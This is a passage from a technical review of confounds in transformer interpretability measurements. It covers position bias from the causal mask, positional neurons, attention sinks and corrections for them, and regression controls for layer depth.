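where H now stands for the number of layers. The average density is 1. In the middle of a 24-layer network's context the formula gives about 10⁻²⁶, which sounds like a total loss of the middle. But paths that use attention in some layers and the residual connection in others raise the floor enormously. In an actual untrained network with 24 layers, the peak was only about 100 times the trough.

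That network was Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and a context of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured influence as the length of the gradient of the final position's summed logits with respect to each input vector. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, as did the profiles with and without RoPE, the model's positional encoding. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The similarity with and without it fits the theory, because rotating a random vector with no preferred direction leaves its distribution unchanged. Untrained GPT-2 Small and Medium, which use learned position vectors instead, had the same U shape.

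The U shape persisted after pretraining, and the ratio of peak to trough rose to about 1,000 in the pretrained Qwen2. Training also added sharp local spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model's profile had spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's profile stayed smooth. A spike at a document boundary is therefore evidence of learned behaviour, unlike the broad U shape.

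Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address trained models directly. They describe the step at layer t as a mixture,

(1 − λₜ) × residual path + λₜ × attention,

and multiply the steps together, a method called attention rollout. They estimate λₜ separately for each layer from the norms of the residual stream and the attention output, without using any measurement of influence. They then compared the predicted profiles with gradient-based influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 3 to 176 billion parameters.

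The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that influence has to move, as a share of the context, to turn one profile into the other. Attention alone had a mean error of 0.62. Fixing λ at one half, a common convention, lowered it only to 0.60. This small improvement makes sense because after 36 layers the pure residual path would keep only (1/2)³⁶ of the last token. With the measured mixture, the error fell to 0.09.

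The results for the ALiBi models are better evidence about architecture than those for the RoPE models. ALiBi, which five of the ten models use, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount per token of distance. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the part of each attention score that depends on content to zero, and the errors on one corpus of web text were still only 0.02 to 0.15. Doing the same for the RoPE models would also have deleted the positional signal, so they instead used contributions averaged over a corpus, and those averages include whatever the model learned.

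The two accounts differ on where the trained profile comes from. Chowdhury objects that mixing weights taken from a trained model can't separate architecture from learning. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that a constant mixture gives the wrong shape, because influence declines across the context and then jumps at the last token, whereas trained models have a broad rise towards the end. In a deep enough network, a constant mixture also collapses onto the first token. They find that encodings which favour nearby tokens strengthen the right side of the profile, while in Chowdhury's random network the encoding has no effect.

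I think both papers are mostly right about their own case. A random network has the spike. Chowdhury also reports that pretraining spreads it over the last 10 to 15% of tokens, which is the broad rise that the constant mixture misses. Neither paper measures how well a model retrieves facts from the middle of a prompt, so the link to the well-known weakness there ("lost in the middle") remains a plausible guess. The effect on gradient-based scores is more certain, because if a prompt template always puts the instruction first and the question last, both will tend to score higher than the text between them.

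### Positional neurons

Some neurons in trained models respond strongly to token position and hardly at all to the text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found them in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They had first noticed neurons that fired only at the first few positions of any text. They then recorded how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They called a neuron positional if the mutual information between its activity and the position exceeded 0.05. Mutual information measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active.

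In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons switched on and off over regular ranges, and together they covered every position. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models had none and had cruder patterns instead, such as "active before a certain position". A small model trained without positional encoding also developed positional neurons, but not oscillating ones.

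A positional neuron can look selective for any content that clusters at the positions where it fires. Suppose a neuron fires at the first 100 of 2,048 positions and nowhere else, and 60% of greetings occur in that range. The neuron then fires on 60% of greetings but only about 5% of all tokens. A researcher who collects the examples that activate it most strongly will find greetings, titles and bylines, and may well call it a greeting neuron, even though it fires on every token in the first 100 positions.

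The mutual-information test would flag this neuron, but a low score doesn't rule out position dependence in a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron's activity depends only on position, its mutual information with position equals the entropy of that activity, which is low when the neuron rarely fires. The neuron above scores about 0.20 nats. One that fires at exactly the first five positions scores about 0.02, well under the threshold, although position completely determines its activity.

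### Position in brain-prediction studies

The clearest case of a positional signal being mistaken for something more interesting comes from neuroscience. Researchers feed a text to a language model, use its activations to predict the brain activity of people reading the same text, and call the accuracy on held-out data a brain score. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that even untrained models had surprisingly high brain scores, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

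In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded one image of brain activity per sentence. Feghhi and colleagues predicted these images from the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL, from each sentence's position in its passage and its length in words, and from combinations of these. Position and length accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. After correction for multiple testing, adding the network's activations to position and length did not significantly improve the prediction in any part of the brain they examined.

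Feghhi and colleagues also explain how a random network encodes sentence position and length. GPT2-XL adds a vector for each position, and even random position vectors make sentences at the same place in a passage look alike. The MLP outputs have a positive average, and because the researchers summed activations over each sentence's tokens, the sums tended to grow with sentence length. The position signal depends on the positional encoding and the length signal on how they pooled tokens, so neither is quite the causal-mask effect described above.

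Position and length also accounted for 39% and 61% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. In another dataset, made up of electrode recordings of people reading eight-word sentences, word position accounted for all of the untrained network's predictive power and about 82% of the trained network's.

A follow-up, *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025), mostly replicated the result for models of about GPT-2's size but not for larger ones. It tested untrained models of many sizes on the same brain images and on other data, including three sets of reading times. On the brain images, sentence position and length alone predicted about as well as several of the smallest untrained models. Beyond the size of GPT2-XL, however, adding an untrained model to those two features improved predictions more and more as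 model size increased.

Lin and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of predictors. A larger model has longer activation vectors, and a large random network acts as a reservoir, a fixed store of scrambled recent inputs from which a regression can pick out whatever improves its predictions. On the brain images, the way they divided the data may also contribute. They followed Schrimpf and colleagues, whose 2021 analysis, as Feghhi and colleagues had found, assigned sentences to training and test sets at random. Neighbouring sentences then end up in both sets, and because brain activity changes slowly, a model can score well just by encoding which sentences are close in time. A set of features containing only that information outscored the trained GPT2-XL. The random split can't fully explain the growth, since the untrained models' predictive power also grew with size on all three sets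 of reading times. The original finding is still best supported in its narrow form, which is that position and length explain the brain scores of untrained networks up to about the size of GPT2-XL.

### Correcting for position

The most direct correction is to compare tokens at equal positions. The supposed greeting neuron no longer appears selective when greetings at positions 1 to 100 are compared with other tokens in the same range. This works only if both kinds of token occur at the same positions. If every text in the sample opens with a title, there is no ordinary token at position 1 to compare it with. For gradient-based scores, the texts must also have equal lengths, because the U-shaped profile depends on distance from the end as well as from the start. Position in the sentence or passage may matter more than position in the context, as it did in the brain data.

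An alternative to searching for matching tokens is to shift the text by adding a prefix. A neuron that responds to content should then fire on the same words, while one that responds to position should fire at the same indices. The choice of prefix determines what this tests. Padding tokens hidden by the attention mask don't change how many vectors each token averages, so the causal-mask signal is unchanged at each token, and in a model with RoPE, hidden padding has no effect. Visible text does change the average, but it also adds content, and an unrelated paragraph may change how the model processes the sentence after it. Averaging over many different prefixes reduces that problem. A prefix also takes over the first position, whose peculiarities are covered in the next section.

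Subtracting the mean activation at each position, computed over many texts, takes less compute. This removes the contribution of learned position vectors and any other shift that is the same in every text. It does not remove the variance signal of Chi and colleagues, because the attention outputs in their calculation already have mean zero at every position. In their random network, a score that counts how often one entry of that output exceeds 0.1 would be about 37% at position 1, 15% at position 10 and 0.06% at position 100, with or without the subtraction. Dividing by the standard deviation at each position would stop that score from varying with position, but it would leave the similarity between neighbouring tokens, since rescaling a vector does not change its direction.

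Subtracting each position's mean can also remove too much. If the first token of every text is a capitalized word, the mean at position 1 includes the model's response to capitals. The mean is also noisy at late positions because few texts are that long.

The remaining correction, used in the brain studies, is to add position as a competing predictor and measure what the activations explain beyond it. A single linear term for position can't capture a neuron that switches on and off every few hundred tokens, so a separate indicator for each position or range is safer. Ordinary ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, tends to underweight a few position features when they are fitted alongside thousands of activations. Feghhi and colleagues therefore gave each group of predictors its own penalty. They also kept whole passages together when splitting the data.

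Even a well-built regression can't separate the effect of position from that of the process of interest when the two rise together. In the electrode data, activity changes strongly from word to word across a sentence, probably because readers are assembling its meaning as they go. A predictor for word position accounts for that change, so removing its contribution also removes some of the language processing the study was meant to measure.

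## Attention sinks and context length in attention scores

In most trained language models, the first token of the text is an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of the attention whatever the token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) gives the first token's average weight as 0.708 in Llama-3.1-8B. It lists the same figure for a 3-billion-parameter model, possibly a copying error, and 0.632 for a 1-billion-parameter model. The other tokens share the remaining attention, so almost any score computed from attention weights depends heavily on the sink.

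### Detecting a sink

The most common test averages the weight on the first token over all rows of a head's attention matrix and flags the head if the average exceeds a threshold τ:

(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ₁ > τ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight from token i to token j and N is the number of tokens. Another test looks for the sink tokens themselves. It adds up all the attention that each token receives and flags tokens whose total is more than τ times the average total. Su and colleagues mention a study that set τ to 1,000. Each row of weights sums to one, so the N totals add up to N and their average is exactly 1. No total can exceed N, which means that with τ = 1,000 a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink, even if one token receives all the attention.

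The first test also depends on text length. Under the causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/i in row i. The average over all rows is 0.29 for a text of 10 tokens, 0.11 for 40 tokens and 0.003 for 3,000. A head with no preference for any token can therefore look like a sink head on short texts.

One remedy is to measure only the second half of the rows, as Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) do in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. For 40 tokens, this lowers the average score under even attention to 0.034. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, skip only the first row and take 1/N as the score of an even head. By that baseline, an average score of 0.5 over 160 tokens is 80 times the even head's score. But an even head scores 1/i in row i, which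 averages 0.029 over rows 2 to 160, so the true ratio is about 17.

### How sinks form

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces the weights in each row to sum to one. Even when no key matches the query well, the weight has to go somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first one. If this is right, a head that can be switched off some other way should not form a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite a test by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate, which multiplies each head's output by a number that depends on the input, cut the average to 4.8%. Gating did not have this effect in Rizwan and colleagues' models, which have about a million parameters, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

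The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Ran-Milo and colleagues, who traced it in the smallest GPT-2. Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's attention score by the same amount for every query. For the first token the amount is unusually large, for the following reasons:

1. The first layer's MLP turns the learned vector for position 1 into a vector with three huge entries.
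2. The key matrices of later layers turn those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.
3. The dot product of the two therefore gives the first token a high score from every later token, whatever the text.

They tested these steps on 300 texts of 40 tokens by changing one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
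| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. But the same mechanism can't explain sinks in general, because many models have no query biases, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces sinks using whatever components the architecture has.

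The attention sink's location isn't completely fixed. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted the same special token into every training text. This token became the sink when it was at position 2, but the first token remained the sink when the special token was at about position 16 or later.

### Why a sink lets a head write almost nothing

The sink's value vector is usually very short, so attention to it adds little to the head's output, and a high sink weight largely suppresses that output. Suppose a head places 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 on tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The sink adds a vector of length 0.045 and the other tokens add at most 0.1, so the output is at most 0.145 long. If all the attention went to the other tokens, the output could be as long as 1.

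Direction matters as well as length. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the sink's value vectors point partly against those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a similarity of about +0.2 with each other. Attention to the sink therefore cancels part of what the remaining attention writes. If s is the sink weight, v the sink's value vector and w the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their attention, the squared length of the output is

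s²‖v‖² + 2s(1 − s) v·w + (1 − s)²‖w‖².

With ‖v‖ = 0.3, ‖w‖ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2 between them, the output has a minimum length of 0.27 at a sink weight of about 0.88, compared with 0.30 at a weight of 1. Cunningham and Cirone attribute this minimum below full sink weight to the opposing directions. But a perpendicular sink vector would also produce one, with a length of 0.29 at a weight of 0.92, so the opposition only lowers the minimum and moves it to a smaller sink weight.

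### Entropy, distance and attention to a target

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row with weights aⱼ it is −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token. A sink can make this number almost meaningless:

| Weight on the sink | Remaining weight | Entropy (nats) | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 on each of ten tokens | 0.56 | 2.30 |
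| 0.9 | 0.1 on one token | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 on one token | 0.69 | 0 |

The last column is computed after dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. By that measure, the first head spreads its attention over ten tokens and the other two are completely focused. Yet the raw entropies of the first two heads are close, and the third head's is the highest.

The reason is that the entropy of a row splits into two parts:

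H = h(s) + (1 − s) × H_rest.

Here h(s) is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy without the sink. At s = 0.9, h(s) is 0.33 for any head, and a difference in H_rest between two heads changes their total entropy by only a tenth as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

Attention distance, the average number of tokens between a query and the tokens it attends to, is even more sensitive. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to the previous token has an average distance of about 899 at position 1,000 and about 89 at position 100. With the sink removed, the distance is 1 at both positions. Ranking heads by raw distance would class this previous-token head as long-range.

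An attention sink can make a head's score for attention to a target too low or too high. A head with 0.9 on the sink and 0.1 on the target scores lower than a head with no sink and 0.2 on the target, although all of the first head's non-sink attention goes to the target. If the target is a span that contains the first token, such as an instruction at the start of the prompt, every sink head gets a high score. The sink can also create correlations between scores for unrelated targets, because both scores contain the factor 1 − s, where s is the attention on the sink, and tend to fall together as s rises. Sinks are weaker in GPT-2's first few layers and its last layer, so part of that shared variation varies with depth.

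### The separate effect of row length

Removing the sink doesn't make early and late tokens comparable. A row with m available tokens has a maximum entropy of ln m, which is 2.30 at position 10 and 6.91 at position 1,000. A head that attends evenly therefore looks more diffuse at later positions, and so does any head that spreads part of its attention over the whole context. Under even attention, each token's share falls from 0.1 to 0.001 between these positions, so a fixed cutoff of 0.1 is much stricter at later positions.

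A common correction is to divide each row's entropy by ln m. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) uses this normalized entropy to sort the tokens in a reasoning model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training only on the 20% of tokens with the lowest normalized entropy was stable, while five of eight runs on the highest 20% collapsed. Training only on the front or the back of the answers did not reproduce this pattern, which suggests that position does not explain it.

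Dividing entropy by ln m suits heads whose attention widens as the text grows. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over the last ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30 at every position from 10 onwards, so it needs no correction. Dividing by ln m lowers its score from 1 at position 10 to 0.33 at position 1,000. Comparing rows at the same position avoids assuming either pattern.

Li and colleagues also found that low-entropy tokens concentrated their attention on fewer positions under every definition of entropy they used, but the differences in attention distance changed with the definition. This may be partly because their entropy formula includes the sink, and more weight on the sink lowers the entropy of most rows and increases attention distance.

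### Inactive heads

If a sink works as an off switch, the weight on the first token should identify heads that do nothing for a given input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this against several alternatives. They started with six scores:

- the average weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the rows
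- the norm of the first token's value vector
- the average norm of all value vectors
- the norm of the head's output at the last token
- the average norm of the head's output

Dividing each score by its layer's average gives six more scores, which are layer-relative. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues added them because raw scores differ so much between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest among the heads in layer 0 and the smallest in layer 27. This kind of drift in value norms has to be checked in each model.

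They applied all 12 scores to 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each MMLU question, they computed a score for every head, set the outputs of heads with scores beyond a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. They varied the threshold to remove up to about 30% of heads, and measured how many they could remove using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. On average, they could remove 4.61% of heads using the first-token score and 12.18% using the best of the other eleven, so relying on the first token missed removable heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads.

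The layer-relative output norm, averaged over all tokens, was the most successful score. It ranked first in eight models and among the top three in 13. First-token weight was the best score in three models, by at most 1.2 percentage points. First-token weight did worst in the OLMo models, where it identified 0.4% to 2.1% of heads, compared with 8% to 21% for the layer-relative output norm.

The 12.18% has an advantage because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same benchmark. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the layer-relative output norm had found no heads in the six models where it wasn't best, its average over the 14 models would be 8.3%, still well above 4.61%. The result also held on two other benchmarks. The averages were 21.38% and 10.01% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 14.45% and 6.90% on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution.

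The first-token score also depended more on the dataset than the layer-relative output norm did. Flagging 15% of the heads in one OLMo model required a first-token threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. On MMLU the flagged heads were mostly in late layers, while on PIQA they included more than half the heads in layer 3. For the layer-relative output norm, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the share of flagged heads in each layer was similar across datasets. Text length probably explains part of this difference. The MMLU prompts included five worked examples and often ran to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts had no examples. Heads in early layers often spread their attention evenly, which gives the first token more weight in a short text. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed the same model longer and longer pieces of three documents, the number of heads flagged by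 the first-token score fell steadily.

A high sink weight doesn't prove that a head is redundant. In models that process several kinds of media, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found high sink scores both in heads whose removal improved performance and in heads whose removal reduced it. A small output norm doesn't prove redundancy either, so the ablation is the important part of the inactive-heads study.

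### Features that follow the first token

The first token also affects the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features in Llama-3-8B that track parts of speech. They selected features on a large collection of annotated text, then tested them on short template sentences such as "I saw the cute cat" and "There is a dog".

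Every template for the test sentences starts with a word that the annotation scheme counts as a pronoun, so several features that seemed to mark pronouns could instead have been marking the first position. To check this, Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of each sentence and ran the model again. In the example they show, the features that had fired on "I" now fired on the number. They report the same behaviour in all the cases they tested.

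This is the prefix test from the previous section, and here a prefix of two tokens is enough. The test doesn't imply that every feature they selected for pronouns is a first-token feature, because they selected features on ordinary text, where pronouns occur at many positions. But they could still have selected a feature that fires only on first tokens if many sentences in that text begin with pronouns.

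### Sinks away from the first token

Any score or correction that assumes the sink is at the first position will fail in some models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the sink in Qwen2.5-7B tends to be the second token, while Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B divide the weight between two sinks. This probably helps explain why the first-token score did so badly in the OLMo models. In BERT, many heads attend to special markers such as the sentence separator. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can also act as a local sink.

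Some newer models include a learned sink parameter, an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention weight but doesn't correspond to a token, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than one. According to the same paper, the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention, so the total sink weight has to include both the first token's weight and the weight absorbed by the learned sink.

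In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, the sink can move between steps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that these moving sinks often fall on mask tokens or white space, and that the sink consistently has the smallest norm. Image generators depart even more clearly from the usual first-token sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, the first token received the most attention in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

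### Comparing the corrections

The simplest correction, used in the entropy example, drops the sink and divides the other weights in each row by 1 − s. The rescaled weights show where a head attends apart from the sink, but not how much of its attention goes there. A head with 0.999 of its attention on the sink and 0.001 on the target gets a rescaled target score of 1, the same as a head that attends only to the target.

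*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a milder version to set each response token's weight in training. It resets the first K tokens to the average weight and rescales the rest. With K = 5 and a response of 100 tokens, the first five get 0.01 each and the other 95 share 0.95. The method assumes that opening phrases matter little, an assumption its developers checked only by inspecting their data.

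Multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the token's value vector requires no assumption about where the sink is. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average entropy over all tokens from 1.21 to 2.30, most of the way to the 2.58 obtained when the first token was also excluded. But value norms differ between layers, so comparing unnormalized products across layers reintroduces the depth confound. Dividing each product by its layer's average reduces this confound.

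Norms also ignore direction. Cunningham and Cirone therefore define a contribution weight,

cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o),

where vⱼ is the token's value vector after the output matrix and o is the attention output. The contributions sum to one, and a negative value means that a token opposes the output. When o is the combined output of all heads in the layer, the first token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.142, a fifth of its attention weight. Attention weight alone explains only 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens.

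To test the measure, they deleted value vectors in order of their scores in four models and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Deleting the vectors ranked highest by contribution weight hurt prediction more than deleting those ranked highest by raw attention or value-weighted attention, and deleting the lowest-ranked vectors hurt it less. They did not delete sink tokens in these main experiments, so the results are evidence about ordinary tokens.

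Dynamic detection first finds the sinks, then applies one of these corrections. Wu and Summa rank tokens by the attention they receive, separately for each head and each step. In a causal language model, early tokens tend to rank higher because more rows can attend to them, so each token's total should be divided by that number of rows. A content word that many later tokens attend to would still qualify as a sink, but also requiring a small value norm would exclude many of these words. Cunningham and Cirone count a token as a sink if its internal vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the marker at the start of the text, a test that doesn't use attention weights.

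### What is lost with the sink weight

All of these corrections treat the sink as noise, which is only partly right in language models. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's prediction error rose steadily. When they allowed their deletion test to remove sinks, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. By the test's own criterion, tokens whose removal does that much damage are critical, even if they carry little meaning, but Cunningham and Cirone describe the result as attention wrongly ranking sinks as critical.

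The importance of the start-of-text token is also separate from that of the heads that attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that removing this token can badly harm a model that depends on it, even if some of the heads that mostly attend to it are expendable.

Sinks seem to matter less in diffusion models. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main sinks in these models causes only small losses. In Stable Diffusion 3, removing the top sink for each head in one layer changed a score for how well the image matches the prompt by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). But removing sinks changed the images about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens.

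For interpretability, rescaling mainly loses information about when a head is active. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from computer code. The sink weight can show this kind of difference, while the rescaled weights may have the same pattern on both kinds of text. Reporting the sink weight s with the rescaled entropy H_rest preserves both pieces of information, and each row's original entropy can be recovered from them using H = h(s) + (1 − s) × H_rest.

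## Adjusting for depth and token mix by regression and reweighting

Regression and reweighting change the comparison rather than the scores, which the corrections so far adjust directly. Regression compares each component with others at the same depth, and reweighting gives two collections of text the same mix of tokens. Either method can remove a real effect along with a false one, so a researcher first has to decide whether to adjust for depth at all.

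### When depth is part of the mechanism

Suppose that attention to the answer and ablation damage correlate across a model's heads. One possible causal diagram is

attention score ← depth → ablation damage.

Here depth moves each score for a separate reason. Removing a late head may do more damage because fewer layers remain to compensate, while attention to the answer rises with depth for some unrelated reason. Depth is then a confound, and comparing heads within layers removes it. Another possible diagram is

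depth → retrieval function → attention score and ablation damage.

In this case, training has put the retrieval heads in the late layers. Both scores are high there because those heads retrieve, so depth is part of the mechanism.

Adjusting for depth in the second case removes real signal. Suppose four early heads have the score pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and four late heads have the same pairs with 10 added to every number. The correlation is 0.99 across all eight heads and zero within each layer. Zero is the correct answer if the first diagram is right. But if the second is right, the late heads do retrieve, and the adjustment removes the evidence because the function differs only between layers.

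Both diagrams are consistent with the same numbers, so regression can't show which one is correct. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) makes the general point that researchers must specify the effect of interest and the causal structure before they can determine which controls to use. Other evidence can help identify the structure. For example, if norm growth created the gap between early and late heads, dividing by the residual stream norm should shrink it.

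*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a case where depth is probably part of the mechanism. It examined heads that matter for two-step questions, where the model has to find an intermediate "bridge" fact before the final answer. Fourteen heads mattered mainly for the bridge, nine mainly for the answer, and 31 for both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads (p = 0.016 when the two labels were shuffled). If a model needs the bridge before it can produce the answer, this difference in depth is part of how it answers the question, and subtracting layer averages would remove much of that difference.

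Output norm raises the same problem as depth. If a head has its effect by writing a long vector, the diagram is

function → output norm → ablation damage,

and the norm is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises leaving mediators out of a regression when the total effect is of interest, because adjusting for one blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. Adjusting for a mediator can also create an effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) shows that if some unmeasured variable influences both the mediator and the outcome, the regression can find a direct effect where none exists.

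Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, scored the 192 heads in six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B on copying in English text and measured the damage from removing each head on four non-language tasks. Four of the five heads whose removal did the most damage were among the top 38 for copying, which has a probability of 0.006 under random sampling. But among the 32 heads of layer 26, tested on a robotic task, copying score and damage were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.37). The change of task may explain some of this, but the six-layer result can't be assumed to hold within a single layer. Bektursun also regressed out the norm of each head's output weights, and layer 26's best-known copying head stayed in fourth place, which is some evidence that the norm alone does not explain its effect. A drop would have been ambiguous, since the norm could be a mediator.

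### Regression on layer indicators

A layer indicator is a variable that equals 1 for the components of one layer and 0 for all others. Regressing a score on the full set of indicators predicts every component's score by the average of its layer, so the residual is simply the score minus that average. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals:

r = corr(xᵢ − x̄ₗ, yᵢ − ȳₗ),

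where l is the layer of component i. For the six heads in the earlier toy example, it gives −1 instead of +0.95. Each layer uses up one degree of freedom, so a test on n components in L layers has n − L − 1 left, or 131 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

The same method works for confounds other than depth, and it can distinguish between two measures with similar raw scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested whether attention in a transformer trained on gene activity recovers known regulatory links between genes. On a scale where chance is 0.5, attention scored 0.66 and plain correlation between genes scored 0.63. After regression on expression-related confounds, attention fell to 0.54, losing about three quarters of its advantage over chance, while correlation fell only to 0.62.

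Subtracting layer averages does not remove differences in spread between layers. If two scores both grow in proportion to the stream's norm, their residuals in layer 41 of GPT-2 XL will be about 4.9 times as large as in layer 5, and a head in layer 41 will count about 24 times as much in the correlation. Dividing each residual by its layer's standard deviation prevents this.

The method also summarizes all layers with one number. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* correlated a head's stability, or how well it matches a head in retrained copies of the model, with the damage from removing it, separately within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, meaning that unstable heads mattered more in later layers. A single partial correlation would have hidden this trend.

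Many studies control for depth with one linear term, the layer index, instead of an indicator for each layer. That works if both scores rise or fall steadily with depth. But suppose the layer averages of both scores are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 over five layers. The best straight line through these values is flat, so the linear control leaves the shared peak in the correlation, while layer indicators remove it completely.

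In one eight-layer model in the stability study, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and was higher again in the last layers. Heads in the middle layers were also the least similar to other heads in their layer. Stability and distinctness would therefore correlate across the whole model even if they were unrelated within every layer. A linear depth term in a regression would leave most of that correlation in place.

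Layer indicators require several observations per layer. If a layer has only one, its residual is zero, leaving nothing to correlate. A smooth curve in depth with a few terms is then a reasonable compromise.

### Two studies of steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the linear control. At each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Billa applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream and recorded how often the top token was already the correct answer. Billa then added a steering vector there and measured the rise in the probability of a target token. Doing this for each of five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, gave 130 pairs of scores.

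The rank correlation between accuracy and steering effect was 0.777, but both rise with depth. Controlling for layer index gave a partial correlation of 0.507 (p < 10⁻⁹). Within single families, the partial correlations ranged from 0.372 for geography, which was not significant, to 0.869 for sequences such as the days of the week. The control seems to have been a single linear term. Within families, it cannot have been a set of layer indicators, because each layer has only one observation.

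A straight line fits these profiles badly. For arithmetic, accuracy was zero up to layer 19, reached 0.69 at layer 23, and was still 0.57 at layer 25. A line through all 26 values accounts for 45% of their variance. If two scores shared only this profile, and each had independent noise with half the profile's variance, their correlation would be about 0.67 before the linear adjustment and 0.52 after it, slightly above the reported 0.507. A shared late rise could therefore produce the reported correlation, although this doesn't show that the correlation is spurious. Layer indicators would be a better test for the pooled data, since they would compare the five families at the same layer.

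Billa also shuffled the steering effects across layers within each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles gave a correlation as high as 0.777. But this shuffle moves values between layers, like the one in the toy example, so it can't rule out a shared rise with depth. Billa then kept only the points with accuracy above zero, all of which lie in the last ten layers. The correlation remained positive, while layer index alone no longer distinguished effective layers from ineffective ones. This second check is more useful evidence because it removes most of the shared rise, but Billa reports no coefficients for it, and restricting the range of layers weakens any correlation with layer index.

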